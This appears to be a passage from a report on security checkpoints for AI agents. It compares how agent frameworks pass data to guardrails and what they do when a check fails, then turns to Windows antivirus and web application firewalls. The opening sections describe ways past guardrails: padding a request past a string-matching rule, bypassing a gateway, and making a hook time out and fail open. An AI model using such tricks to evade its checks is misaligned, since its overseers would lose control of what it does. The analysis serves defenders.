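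Sometimes the check runs but covers only part of an action. The Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source industry body, describes a case in agentgateway, a proxy for traffic between agents, models and tools. A rule was meant to block any request containing a forbidden string. When someone put the string after a long stretch of padding, the rule checked only the start of the request and the gateway forwarded all of it.

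A gateway also can't check traffic that bypasses it. An administrator can close this gap by blocking other routes or by giving the necessary credentials only to the gateway. Either way, the gateway's coverage depends on operating system or network controls.

### What current frameworks pass to a check

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, offers six hooks, according to LangChain's *Custom middleware*. Four run at the start and end of the agent's work and before and after each model call, and they receive the agent's state, including the list of messages. Of the other two, one wraps each model call and the other wraps each tool call. The tool wrapper receives the tool's name and arguments and controls whether the tool runs. Developers can add fields to the state, so they could store origin labels there, but they would have to write the code that assigns and enforces the labels.

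NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* connects NeMo Guardrails to two of LangChain's six hooks, the ones that run before and after each model call. The agent calls the model again after every tool call, so the input rails run again after the mail search returns the forged email.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an input guardrail receives the same input as the agent, and an output guardrail receives the agent's answer. A tool guardrail receives the proposed call before the tool runs and the result afterwards. In the JavaScript version, input guardrails run alongside the agent by default to save time. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail flags the input. Developers can make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish, which adds some delay.

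LiteLLM sends checks over the network. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes a format that lets a security company connect its product without changing LiteLLM's code. Before a chat model call, the check can receive:

- the text and images in the request
- the full list of messages with their roles
- definitions of the tools the model may use
- identifiers for the user and team.

After the model call, the check receives the model's text and tool calls, but no longer receives the full messages or tool definitions. If the model proposes new bank details, the check gets the account number without the email it came from. A security company could save the earlier request and match it to the later one using an identifier from LiteLLM, but it would have to build this itself. LiteLLM can also check the results of Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools before the model reads them, according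 to LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails*.

A Claude Code hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments. For an MCP tool, it also receives the server's name and the source of the server's definition. The hook can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, postpone it in some sessions, or rewrite the arguments. A hook that runs after the call also receives the result.

Agentgateway sends each MCP message, such as a request to list tools or run one, to a separate policy server that can allow, change or reject it. Before this feature existed, according to agentgateway, an outside server had to piece the message together from raw web traffic. Of the eight checkpoints in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the gateway can cover the four around model calls and tool calls (agentgateway, 2026). The other four, at startup, input, output and shutdown, need code inside the agent.

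All five interfaces can pass on tool calls as well as text, a large advance on a classifier that reads only chat messages. None appears to have a field for the model's activations or a standard label for where a value came from. An information-flow defense can still use the tool hooks to block a call, but its developers have to track the data themselves.

### When the check itself fails

When a check crashes, loses its network connection or takes too long, a system that fails open lets the action go ahead, and one that fails closed stops it. The defaults differ widely, even between products from the same company. For example, the late-2025 version of OpenAI's separate Guardrails library treats a broken check as a pass by default, according to its *Quickstart*.

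| Interface | Default when a check fails | How a developer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain middleware | An error that nobody's code catches stops the agent; no general time limit | Catch the error and choose what happens next |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | The application continues as if the check had passed | Turn on a strict mode that raises an error |
| LiteLLM's generic interface | An error or timeout blocks the request | Let requests through on any error, or only if the check is unreachable |
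| Anthropic's Claude Code, command and web hooks | After most errors and timeouts, the tool call continues to the normal permission checks | Set the hook to block on failure |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, callback hooks | A timeout blocks the tool call | Set a different time limit |
| agentgateway, rules that deny requests | A rule that can't be evaluated doesn't reject the request | Write the rule as a condition for allowing requests |

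LangChain advises developers not to let errors in middleware crash the agent. That is sensible for a logging tool, but if a developer applies it to a security check by catching the error and carrying on, the check fails open.

In the Agents SDK, a tool that needs a person's approval doesn't run until someone grants it, and the application can save the agent's state in the meantime. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

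In Claude Code, a hook script that ends with exit code 1, the usual signal for failure on Unix systems, normally doesn't block the action. To block it, the hook has to exit with code 2 or return an explicit denial. A mistyped file path has the same effect as a crash and lets the action continue, so a company could believe a policy is in force when the script has never run. Most hooks time out after ten minutes, so a stalled check can delay a payment for that long and then let it continue.

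Failing closed can also block access to healthy services. CNOE (2026), an open-source project for building internal software platforms, found that on a new installation its agent reported every MCP server as unavailable, though all of them were healthy. Agentgateway checked each server with an authorization service and refused the connection if no answer came within 200 milliseconds. Each check took 75 to 150 milliseconds or more, and because the agent contacted all the servers at once, the checks queued and the slower ones timed out. The agent tried each server only once, so it treated a brief delay as a permanent fault.

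Operators can allow more time or more retries, but users then wait longer. In LiteLLM's generic interface, the time limit applies to each attempt, so a five-second limit can hold a request for ten seconds with one retry and thirty seconds with the maximum of five. LiteLLM recommends failing open only where availability matters more than security. Yet its integration with a product from the security company Gray Swan has a thirty-second limit and fails open by default, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*.

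Sample configurations matter because many developers copy them. The sample in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* blocks the request if the check doesn't respond within one second. According to IBM, its ContextForge, another MCP gateway, has a mode that enforces a check's verdicts but ignores its errors. The example in Glama's *ContextForge Plugin Framework*, a copy of IBM's instructions, gives the check thirty seconds and turns off the setting that blocks a request when the check has an error.

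An attacker may be able to cause the failure. If a very long email makes a classifier time out and the hook fails open, the email reaches the model unchecked. Agentgateway's remedy for the padding attack has a similar weakness. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the complete request can't run when the request is too long. If that rule is a ban, the request still goes through, so agentgateway's documentation recommends writing rules as requirements that a request must meet.

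Research tests often leave out such failures. Liang and colleagues, who built a defense that attaches through hooks, assume that every piece of outside content triggers an inspection unless an engineering fault, such as a hook timeout, prevents it. Their measured success rates therefore apply to a company's assistant only while its hooks work, or if the company has set them to fail closed.

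## How antivirus products came to depend on the Windows kernel

An antivirus product needs to examine a file before it runs and block it if it is malicious. On Windows, security companies have done both for decades by putting code in the kernel, the central and most privileged part of the operating system. Microsoft did not release a general way to do much of the same work from outside the kernel until November 2026.

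Most of these products are proprietary, so their history provides evidence about privileged access but little about open licensing. Many cost nothing, though. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.5984* (2011), a decision on Intel's purchase of the antivirus company McAfee, cites an internal McAfee document that put the share of consumers using free security products at 40% to 50%.

### Scanning files as programs open them

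Antivirus products traditionally detect malware by signature scanning. A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware, such as a sequence of bytes. When someone double-clicks an email attachment, a program sends Windows a request to open the file. The antivirus product pauses the request, compares the file with its list of signatures, and blocks the request if it finds a match. The vendor's analysts add signatures as they discover new malware, so a scanner that relies on signatures alone misses malware they haven't seen.

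Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where it keeps them apart from one another and from the kernel, so one program can't easily hold up another's request. A program has to ask the kernel to open a file or start another program, so code inside the kernel can see every such request. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) lists further advantages of running in the kernel. Kernel code can load early in startup, before some malware does. It can also analyze heavy network traffic faster, and malware with administrator rights has more trouble switching it off.

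Some vendors intercepted these requests by modifying the kernel itself, a practice known as kernel patching. *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* (Seltzer, 2006) quotes an explanation by the Windows expert Mark Russinovich, who pioneered the technique with a colleague in 1996 for a monitoring tool. The kernel keeps a table of the services it offers to programs, with a pointer to the code for each one. A driver, a component that runs inside the kernel, can replace one of these pointers with a pointer to its own function. Windows then calls that function whenever a program requests the service, and the function can pass the request on, change it or refuse it.

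The technique works equally well for attackers. In 2005 Sony's copy-protection software used it to act as a rootkit, software that hides itself from the user and security tools. A rootkit in the kernel can intercept an antivirus product's requests and omit its own files from the results.

### The dispute over PatchGuard

Microsoft responded with Kernel Patch Protection, usually known as PatchGuard, which it introduced in 64-bit editions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. PatchGuard checks the kernel for unauthorized changes and shuts the computer down if it finds one. According to Microsoft's *Kernel patch protection for x64-based operating systems*, the forbidden changes include edits to the service table, which the vendors' patches relied on. They also include edits to two tables that the processor uses to handle interrupts and memory and, on some processors, to any part of the kernel's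 code.

Microsoft restricted kernel patching only in 64-bit Windows, because too much existing software patched the 32-bit kernel. The Microsoft architect Scott Field explained in *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* that the company saw the move to 64-bit computers as a chance to start again, since customers would be getting new software for them anyway.

The argument became public in the autumn of 2006, shortly before Windows Vista's release, because Microsoft expected many more people to use the 64-bit version. Symantec spokesman Cris Paden called PatchGuard "a good idea, but it shuts us out", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006). McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports McAfee's complaint that Microsoft was removing a way to intercept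 file access while using its own kernel access to lock out competitors.

Microsoft had recently begun selling security software, so the accusation was serious. The company replied that its own security products had to use the same interfaces as everyone else's. It also pointed to supported alternatives to patching, such as file system filters, which are drivers that Windows calls when a program opens or changes a file. Other interfaces covered network traffic and the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Ben Fathi, who ran Microsoft's security technology unit, said most antivirus products already used such interfaces.

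The British vendor Sophos agreed that it wasn't being locked out of anything. Sophos may have welcomed Symantec's trouble because the two were competitors, but it also competed with Microsoft and needed the same access to files. Its position is fairly good evidence that a vendor could build a working scanner without patching the kernel, but not that every feature of Symantec's or McAfee's products could still work after the change.

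Symantec wanted Microsoft to let certified vendors install code that bypassed PatchGuard, according to Channel Insider's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security*. Field objected that Windows could not reliably distinguish good software from malicious software once both were changing the kernel, and that an attacker could bundle a trusted product with malware to exploit the product's exemption. Patching also made computers less stable. Two products that patched the same service could conflict, and Fathi said vendors' products broke every time Microsoft changed something in the kernel.

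The vendors' best security argument was that determined attackers would get past PatchGuard while legitimate companies obeyed it, so defenders would give up a useful technique that attackers kept. *Assessment of Windows Vista Kernel-Mode Security*, by Symantec researcher Matthew Conover, found that Vista's new kernel protections greatly reduced the opportunities for attack but had weaknesses that malware could use. OSNews reported that Ken Johnson, a Windows kernel specialist, thought PatchGuard protected too few structures to count as a security scheme. He saw it as a way to stop vendors from damaging Windows. Johnson's view supports Microsoft's case on stability but gives some weight to the vendors' doubts about how much security they were getting in return.

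### What the European Commission obtained

The European Commission was already watching Vista for signs that Microsoft was using Windows to favor its other products. According to Microsoft's *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006), the Commission raised five concerns in March 2006, sent 79 questions in July, and in September advised changes in three more areas, including security.

On October 13, Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, announced that the company would make all of the changes worldwide. PatchGuard would stay, but Microsoft would create new kernel interfaces so that vendors could meet their needs without patching the kernel. It would also stop Windows Security Center, which warns users about problems such as a disabled firewall, from repeating an alert that a competitor's product was already sending. The Commission said it had not given Vista a "green light" and would monitor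 the effects on the market, according to Agence Europe (2006).

Microsoft released the code for the Security Center change three days later, but the kernel interfaces took much longer. *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published* (Cherry, 2007) dates the first draft to December 2006. The finished version came with Vista's first service pack, which was still in beta more than a year after the vendors first complained, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft Releases Vista SP1 Details*.

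The settlement changed how vendors attached their products to the kernel, but the products still ran inside it. Vendors replaced unsupported patches with drivers that Windows called through documented interfaces. This made their products more compatible with Windows and with each other, and the official support gave vendors a reason to keep building in the kernel.

A similar question about access arose at the processor level when Intel, the leading maker of PC processors, agreed to buy McAfee in 2010. The Commission noted that security vendors need accurate, current information about new chips, and that some work, such as scanning files, may run more efficiently in hardware. Intel could have given McAfee a head start on both. The Commission approved the purchase in January 2011, subject to Intel's commitments to give competing vendors the information they needed to use its chips as McAfee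 did, and not to obstruct their products.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security product that many large organizations use, watches for suspicious behavior as well as known malware. Part of it is a kernel driver, and CrowdStrike sends this driver new detection rules in what it calls channel files. This lets the company respond to new attacks without releasing a new version of Falcon.

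CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when the company added a type of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The new rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. The first rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the driver never read it. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that checked for a particular value there. The driver read past the end of its list of inputs into memory it could not validly access, which crashed Windows.

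CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules before release assumed the driver would receive all 21 inputs, so it passed the faulty rule. Microsoft's certification didn't catch the mistake either. CrowdStrike submits each new driver version for testing with the rules current at that time, but later rules count as data and can go out without another certification.

When an ordinary program makes this kind of error, only that program crashes, and the user can restart it. Windows cannot safely continue after a serious error in the kernel, so the whole computer stopped. Falcon's driver also loads early in startup to help it catch malware, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, reports that 8.5 million PCs were affected. They included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Geller (2026), a reporter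 for Cybersecurity Dive, puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

PatchGuard could not have prevented this crash, because it looks for changes to the kernel and CrowdStrike's driver hadn't made any. Microsoft's analysis found that the driver had registered as a file system filter, the kind of supported driver that Field had recommended to antivirus companies in 2006. Microsoft had stopped vendors from rewriting the kernel, but a bug in a vendor's own kernel code could still crash the computer.

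Much simpler precautions would probably have avoided most of the damage, so the outage doesn't prove that vendors should have left the kernel. CrowdStrike could have tried the new rule on a small group of computers first, as it now does, or checked the length of the list before reading from it. Microsoft argued that vendors could already keep a small sensor in the kernel and process their updates in user mode, where a failure would be easier to repair. Microsoft had an interest in making that argument, but Falcon's exposure does seem to have been partly a design choice.

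### Moving security products out of the kernel

In September 2024, two months after the outage, Microsoft met with security vendors and government officials. Not all of the vendors wanted to move their products out of the kernel. In Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), the Slovak company ESET said that kernel access had to remain an option so that products could keep detecting new threats.

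That November, Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a program to make Windows fail less often and recover faster. It includes a set of interfaces called the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products watch and block activity from user mode. Microsoft also tightened the rules of its existing partnership program for security vendors. According to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members must now release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft gave some members a private preview of the new interfaces in July 2025.

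The technical objections to user mode were substantial. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on the design of Windows, told Geller that a kernel driver can examine a new process and stop it before it does anything. User-mode software at that time was notified only afterwards, which might be too late for a short-lived process. Malware could also attack a security product more easily if both ran at the same level, and each request from user mode to the kernel would add a delay. Tony Anscombe of ESET worried that customers with slower computers would turn protections off.

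The vendors also had decades of code to sort through. Microsoft asked them to list every feature that depended on the kernel, then designed the interfaces while the vendors adapted their products. About a dozen companies worked closely on the project. Cimpanu reports that Microsoft involved them partly to avoid accusations of favoring its own product, Defender, a suspicion it had faced in 2006.

In March 2026 Geller thought customers might wait years for results. Microsoft released the platform for general use on Windows 11 on November 17. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), the first release covers areas such as files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, which tracks shared system resources. Products can block events as well as receive notice of them, which appears to answer Yosifovich's first objection. Network traffic, which many vendors also monitor from the kernel,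 isn't on Microsoft's list.

Few customers will have noticed any difference by the end of 2026. Microsoft named eight products that would use the platform:

| Product | Planned release |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027, as a preview |
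| ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| SentinelOne Singularity | First half of 2027 |
| Trellix EDRF | First half of 2027 |
| TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

Even these products will move only partly out of the kernel. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, and Anscombe expects some security software to stay in the kernel and the rest to run outside it. Vendors will probably move the simpler features first. A product that keeps even one kernel driver can still crash the computer, although a smaller driver with fewer updates is less likely to.

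### Whether scanning kept out stronger designs

Signature scanning has two well-known alternatives that don't require anyone to have seen the malware before. An integrity checker records the state of a computer's files, usually as a short cryptographic fingerprint of each one, and looks for later changes. Application allowlisting lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list.

| Design | What it compares | Who maintains the reference | What it can miss |
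|---|---|---|---|
| Signature scanning | Files with known malware | The vendor, for all its customers | Malware nobody has analyzed |
| Integrity checking | Files with their recorded state | Whoever approves changes to that computer | Malware already present when the record was made; damage done before the next check |
| Application allowlisting | Programs with an approved list | The company's administrator or the owner of the platform | Misuse of an approved program |

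Allowlisting can be very effective because a newly written virus isn't on anyone's list of approved programs. Microsoft says that a company using its App Control for Business can write a policy that stops nearly all malware, though it is describing its own product, and the result depends on how strict the policy is.

The scanners' position in Windows did not rule out allowlisting. A driver that can stop a new process before it runs can check the program against a list of bad programs or a list of good ones. It also gets far more information than the text-only hooks of many AI guardrails provide. Several products can use this position at once, so a company can try an allowlist without removing its scanner. Microsoft controls Windows and needed no antivirus company's permission to build allowlisting into it. Yet in 2024 it still listed Smart App Control, which blocks untrusted programs, among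 features that were off by default or available only to testers.

The work of maintaining the list is a better explanation. Suppose a company uses 200 programs, each updated monthly. If the list identifies programs by their exact contents, someone has to approve 2,400 changes a year, and each one they miss may stop an employee from working. The company can save effort by trusting everything certain publishers sign, but then it also accepts their mistakes. CrowdStrike's driver, for example, was a certified product from a trusted company, and its customers had chosen to install it.

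Scanning spreads the work across customers much better than lists of approved programs do. Every customer can use a signature written by a vendor's analyst, whereas one company's list may be of little use to another. The Commission found in the Intel case that large organizations wanted security software compatible with their "potentially very diverse installed base" of hardware and software. These organizations also have the most programs to approve. Consumers were often unable or unwilling to compare how well security products worked, so a stronger design wouldn't necessarily have attracted them.

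Allowlisting succeeded on the iPhone, which the Commission gave as an example in 2011. Apple approves the apps, so users don't have to maintain the allowlist themselves. This fits the explanation that allowlists were too much work to maintain on PCs, but it doesn't rule out lock-in, because the iPhone also started without decades of old programs that people expected to keep running. But if old software held allowlisting back on PCs, the obstacle was that Windows would run any program, and the antivirus industry's place in the kernel played little part.

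Integrity checking has spread most easily where one company knows what the correct state is. PatchGuard is an integrity checker for the kernel, and it needs no work from the user because Microsoft decides which changes are legitimate. Windows 11 also checks signatures during startup by default. Files on the rest of the disk change all the time for good reasons, so if a checker reports every change, someone has to sort the harmless ones from the dangerous ones.

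This evidence does not measure how much each cause mattered, so the argument for administrative burden rests on how the designs work and where they have succeeded. It is still stronger than the argument for exclusion, which does not easily explain why Microsoft left its own allowlisting optional.

The vendors' dependence on the kernel probably did delay a version of Windows that outside security code couldn't crash. Microsoft left PatchGuard out of 32-bit Windows to protect existing products, then added kernel interfaces for 64-bit Windows after the vendors and the Commission objected. Twenty years later it was still negotiating with vendors to move their products out of the kernel. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, lock-in is harmful only if switching would have been worth the cost, and it is uncertain whether an earlier move would have been. User mode lacked the necessary interfaces,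 and the vendors had good reasons to doubt that they could protect customers without kernel access. But once Microsoft committed to building those interfaces and brought the main vendors together, the first general release took a little over two years. Developers of agent runtimes, which can give security tools similar privileges, could offer restricted interfaces before vendors come to depend on broader access.

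## How a firewall rule language outlived its engine

A web application firewall checks the requests that reach a website, and often the site's replies. It resembles an AI guardrail more closely than antivirus does, because it reads messages entering and leaving an application and usually needs no change to the application. ModSecurity, the original open-source example, dates from 2002 and has had three owners since its author sold it in 2006. A newer program called Coraza can now do the same job, and both run rules written in SecLang, ModSecurity's language.

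### How a firewall scores a request

A web request has a first line that names the page, headers with details such as the browser type, and sometimes a body, such as form contents. ModSecurity can run inside the web server or on a separate machine in front of it. According to Feisty Duck's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the ModSecurity Handbook, it handles each request and its response in five phases: request headers, request body, response headers, response body and logging. It normally holds the complete request in memory until the rules have run, then does the same with the response. This takes extra memory, but a firewall can't reliably block a request after passing on half of it.

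Each rule specifies which part of the exchange to examine, what test to apply, and what to do if the test succeeds. Rule 920160 of the Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules for ModSecurity, begins like this:

```
SecRule REQUEST_HEADERS:Content-Length "!@rx ^\d+$"
```

The Content-Length header gives the size of the body in bytes, so it should contain only digits. `@rx` compares the header with the pattern `^\d+$`, which means digits from start to finish. The exclamation mark reverses the result, so the rule triggers on "large" but not on "348".

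The Core Rule Set, which belongs to OWASP, a nonprofit organization for application security, gives each request a score. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, each matching rule adds 5 points for a critical problem, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning or 2 for a notice. After the last request rule has run, the firewall refuses the request if its score has reached a threshold, normally 5. The Content-Length rule counts as critical, so with the default settings it can block a request on its own.

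More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a website to treat typed text as a database command. One such attack can easily score 15 or 20 points, whereas a rare attack on the web protocol might match only one rule. If an administrator raises the threshold to 10 to reduce false alarms, the firewall will probably still stop the SQL injection but will let the rarer attack through.

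Administrators can also choose among four "paranoia levels", each stricter than the last. Some rules at level 4 reject nearly everything except letters, digits and a little punctuation. These rules stopped attacks that exploited Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common Java library, before the team had written a rule for it, according to OWASP CRS's *How CRS contributes to PCI DSS compliance*. They also block a lot of legitimate traffic, so somebody has to write exceptions, and a large site can collect a great many over the years.

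### From an Apache module to OWASP

Ivan Ristic began ModSecurity as a hobby while he was responsible for the security of several web products. He considered building a separate program but instead wrote a module for the Apache web server, which already handled connections and most request parsing. In an interview with MyAppSecurity (2007), he said this let him focus on the parts he cared about.

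Apache 1.3 had no interface for intercepting the body of a request. In an early post that LevelBlue still hosts, the project reported that the toughest part had been to "bend the Apache into supporting it". Apache 2 added suitable interfaces, but they were undocumented.

In *The state of ModSecurity in March 2010 (Part 1)*, Ristic (2010) recalled going full time in 2004. In 2006 he completed version 2, a rewrite, and sold his business to Breach Security. Trustwave, a larger security company, bought Breach in 2010.

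In March 2011, Trustwave announced that it would change ModSecurity's license from the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source code, to the Apache license, which has no such requirement. Feisty Duck reports that commercial firewalls then began to include the engine, with the Core Rule Set as their default rules. ModSecurity had already been free for more than eight years, so permission to keep changes private may have mattered more to these companies than the price.

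The rule set's conventions now appear in products from large suppliers. Its rule 949110 compares a request's total score with a threshold. VMware and Cloudflare each document a rule with the same number and purpose in their own firewalls. In Cloudflare's *Evaluation example*, the rule catches a request that scores 26 against a threshold of 25.

### Why version 2 remained the reference

Version 2 depended heavily on Apache's internal code. Its ports to two other web servers, Nginx and Microsoft's IIS, were never as stable as the original. The developers therefore built version 3 as a standalone library that would work with any web server through a small connector. Trustwave declared it ready for production in December 2017.

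Four years later, the Core Rule Set team still developed and tested its rules on version 2, its reference implementation. The team gave several reasons in a December 2021 post, OWASP CRS's *Talking about ModSecurity and the new Coraza WAF*. Version 3 failed some of the rule set's tests, and the team had recently sent Trustwave a list of about a dozen gaps and differences that broke rules. The only public connector was for Nginx, and version 3 on Nginx was much slower than version 2 on Apache.

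This doesn't look like harmful lock-in, because the newer engine did less and ran more slowly. However, version 2 had influenced the standard the team used to judge its successor. The team had written its rules for version 2, so any replacement had to reproduce much of that engine's behavior before users could safely switch.

Trustwave announced in August 2021 that it would end support for ModSecurity in 2024. The Core Rule Set team estimated that repairing both versions of the engine would take about 4,000 hours, and decided instead to work on the rules and make them compatible with other engines. The team was able to do this because it had grown from 3 active developers to 12 since the rule set separated from Trustwave in 2016, while ModSecurity had failed to build an active community.

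Juan Pablo Tosso, a developer from Chile, had meanwhile written Coraza, a new engine for the same language. At the end of 2021 it worked with only one web server, Caddy, but the Core Rule Set team reported that it passed every test in the suite. This meant that Coraza interpreted the rules as intended, but the tests didn't measure how many real attacks the rules would stop.

Coraza was not a complete substitute. Christian Folini, one of the two people who signed the 2021 post, later warned in netnea's *Techniques for a CRS 4 Migration When Things Get Hairy* that Coraza effectively cannot run version 3 of the rule set unless the administrator turns off many rules. The rules relied on a pattern-matching library called PCRE, and Coraza uses RE2, which supports fewer kinds of pattern. The rules therefore depended on the library as well as the rule language. The earlier test result may have come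 from a version of Coraza with a different library. The team solved the problem in version 4 of the rule set by rewriting patterns to work with both PCRE and RE2.

Trustwave began transferring ModSecurity to OWASP on January 25, 2024, and said that coordinating with Coraza would guarantee that both engines implemented the same language. Tosso was less enthusiastic, pointing out in OWASP CRS's *Welcome the newest addition to the OWASP family* that Coraza supports ModSecurity's features and has others that ModSecurity lacks.

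By May 2026, the rule set officially supported three engines, according to OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 7* (2026):

| Engine | Main web server | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity 2 | Apache | The reference for most operators, with full support for the rule set |
| ModSecurity 3 | Nginx | Supported, but operators should test the connector because of past gaps in its support for the language |
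| Coraza | Caddy, with experimental packages for Nginx and Apache | The recommended engine for new installations |

ModSecurity's developers still maintain version 2, almost nine years after its intended successor came out. They released version 2.9.14 in July 2026, partly to fix a bug that affected a new Core Rule Set setting (OWASP CRS, *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS, and 3.3.10 released*, 2026). Hegedus (2026), one of ModSecurity's two leaders, was due to speak at a conference in June 2026 about the project's technical debt and the need for a new major version.

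The Core Rule Set team says that Coraza is widely used in new deployments and that ModSecurity version 2 is the reference for most operators. That fits the pattern expected from switching costs, but it rests on the team's impressions rather than counts. The two groups also have different needs, since many new sites run on cloud systems that don't use Apache.

Switching takes a lot of work. Folini's company, netnea, which helps organizations with these migrations, estimates that moving from version 3 to version 4 of the rule set is likely to take several months, even on the same firewall. Its customers often have confusing exceptions for parts of an application that they retired years ago, and "nobody dares to touch them". Netnea often advises customers to discard their old exceptions and start again. A consultancy has an interest in describing its work as difficult, but the explanation is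 plausible. Most of the work comes from each site's own adjustments, which neither a free license nor a compatible engine can remove.

### Replacing the language

In January 2026, after nearly two decades, the project announced a successor to SecLang. OWASP CRS's *Introducing CRSLang* (2026) lists "Technology Lock-in" first among SecLang's faults. The team complained that the old language tied its rules to ModSecurity and made other engines hard to support. Rules were also hard to read, and an "or" condition needed a workaround.

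CRSLang separates a rule's description, conditions and actions into labeled fields. Rule authors will write in it, but firewalls won't read it directly. A tool will translate the rules into a format each engine supports, including SecLang. The tool also translates old rules into CRSLang. An administrator running Apache with ModSecurity 2 could keep receiving SecLang files and never see CRSLang.

The team plans to adopt the new language in the rule set's next major version. According to OWASP CRS's slides *The future is coming* (2025), the project's other tools have to change before then, and the rules will all move at once. OWASP CRS released version 4.31.0 on November 23, 2026, so the change had not yet happened by that date.

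This is the most direct evidence of lock-in in ModSecurity's history, because the people who maintain the rules identified the problem and found a way to reduce it. If the translation works well and many operators then move to engines that don't use SecLang, the language was probably part of the reason they hadn't moved earlier. However, the team describes harm to rule authors and competing firewalls. A new engine that reads the same requests is a better component, and SecLang could make such engines harder to adopt while having no effect on defenses that work inside the application.

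### The payment-card rule

Companies that handle card payments have another reason to keep a firewall. The major card brands set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes security requirements for any organization that stores, processes or transmits card data. Requirement 6.6 of its standard used to require companies with public websites either to have their applications assessed for vulnerabilities or to install a web application firewall.

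The PCI Security Standards Council said in *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) that a proper assessment could provide "the same (or better) protection" as a firewall if the company corrected the flaws before putting the application online. The Council considered using both ideal but accepted that this might cost too much. It also warned that a firewall didn't remove the need for secure software development. It thought assessment was probably the better option for applications with unusual message formats, which firewalls of the time might not be able to parse.

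Version 4 of the standard, which came out in March 2022, changed the choice in two stages.

| Requirement | When it applied | What it asked of public web applications |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | Before version 4 | An assessment or a firewall |
| 6.4.1 | Version 4, until March 31, 2025 | A specialist assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, with every flaw corrected; or an automated solution |
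| 6.4.2 | After March 31, 2025 | An automated solution that continually detects and prevents attacks |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) confirms that requirement 6.4.2 removes the option of assessing applications instead of using an automated solution. Under requirement 6.6, an online shop could comply by paying specialists to examine its site every month and fixing everything they found. It now ordinarily needs an automated solution as well, even if the assessments protect it better.

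Requirement 6.4.2 of the PCI Security Standards Council's current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) calls for an "automated technical solution", and the accompanying guidance gives a web application firewall as the example. The solution must be up to date, keep logs, and either block attacks or raise alerts that someone investigates immediately. This is slightly broader than OWASP CRS has told readers, since it has said that 6.4.2 mandates a web application firewall.

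It must also be "installed in front of" the application, so a product that works inside the application might not qualify. In its guidance to requirement 6.4.1, the Council mentioned one such technology, runtime application self-protection, which watches a program's behavior as it runs. The guidance to 6.4.2 mentions only firewalls. But 6.4.1 also referred to solutions in front of the application, so the Council may not have meant the phrase strictly. Version 4 also introduced a customized approach, which lets a company meet a requirement's objective in its own way. The objective of 6.4.2 is real-time protection against attacks, and it doesn't specify where the protection sits.

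The rule therefore helps keep firewalls in use whether or not they are still the best choice for a particular company. Requirement 6.2.4 separately calls for development practices that prevent common attacks, so companies can't neglect their code. But a company with a limited security budget may spend first on whatever an assessor will look for.

### Whether firewalls kept out stronger defenses

Parameterized queries are a stronger defense against SQL injection. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname and puts whatever the visitor types inside quotation marks in a database command. If the visitor types O'Brien, the database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker can exploit the same mistake.

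With a parameterized query, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats O'Brien, or anything else sent as the surname, only as a name to look up.

A firewall in front of the website can't provide the same guarantee. It can detect the apostrophe but can't determine how the application will use it, even with better pattern matching. The same request can be harmless to one application and dangerous to another. Language models have no built-in equivalent of the placeholder, though CaMeL creates something similar.

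Firewalls did not prevent parameterized queries from spreading. Java has supported them since 1997, five years before ModSecurity existed. Django and many other web frameworks now create them automatically when a developer uses the normal database functions. The two defenses attach in different places and usually have different maintainers, so a developer can fix a query without telling the firewall's administrator.

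PHP, a popular language for websites, provides a better example of an interface that blocked a defense. Its original functions for the MySQL database accepted a query only as a single piece of text, so programmers who used them could not adopt the stronger defense of supplying values separately, as parameters. PHP gained an interface that accepted parameters in 2004 and dropped the old functions in 2015. Much of the work that remained during those eleven years was rewriting existing applications.

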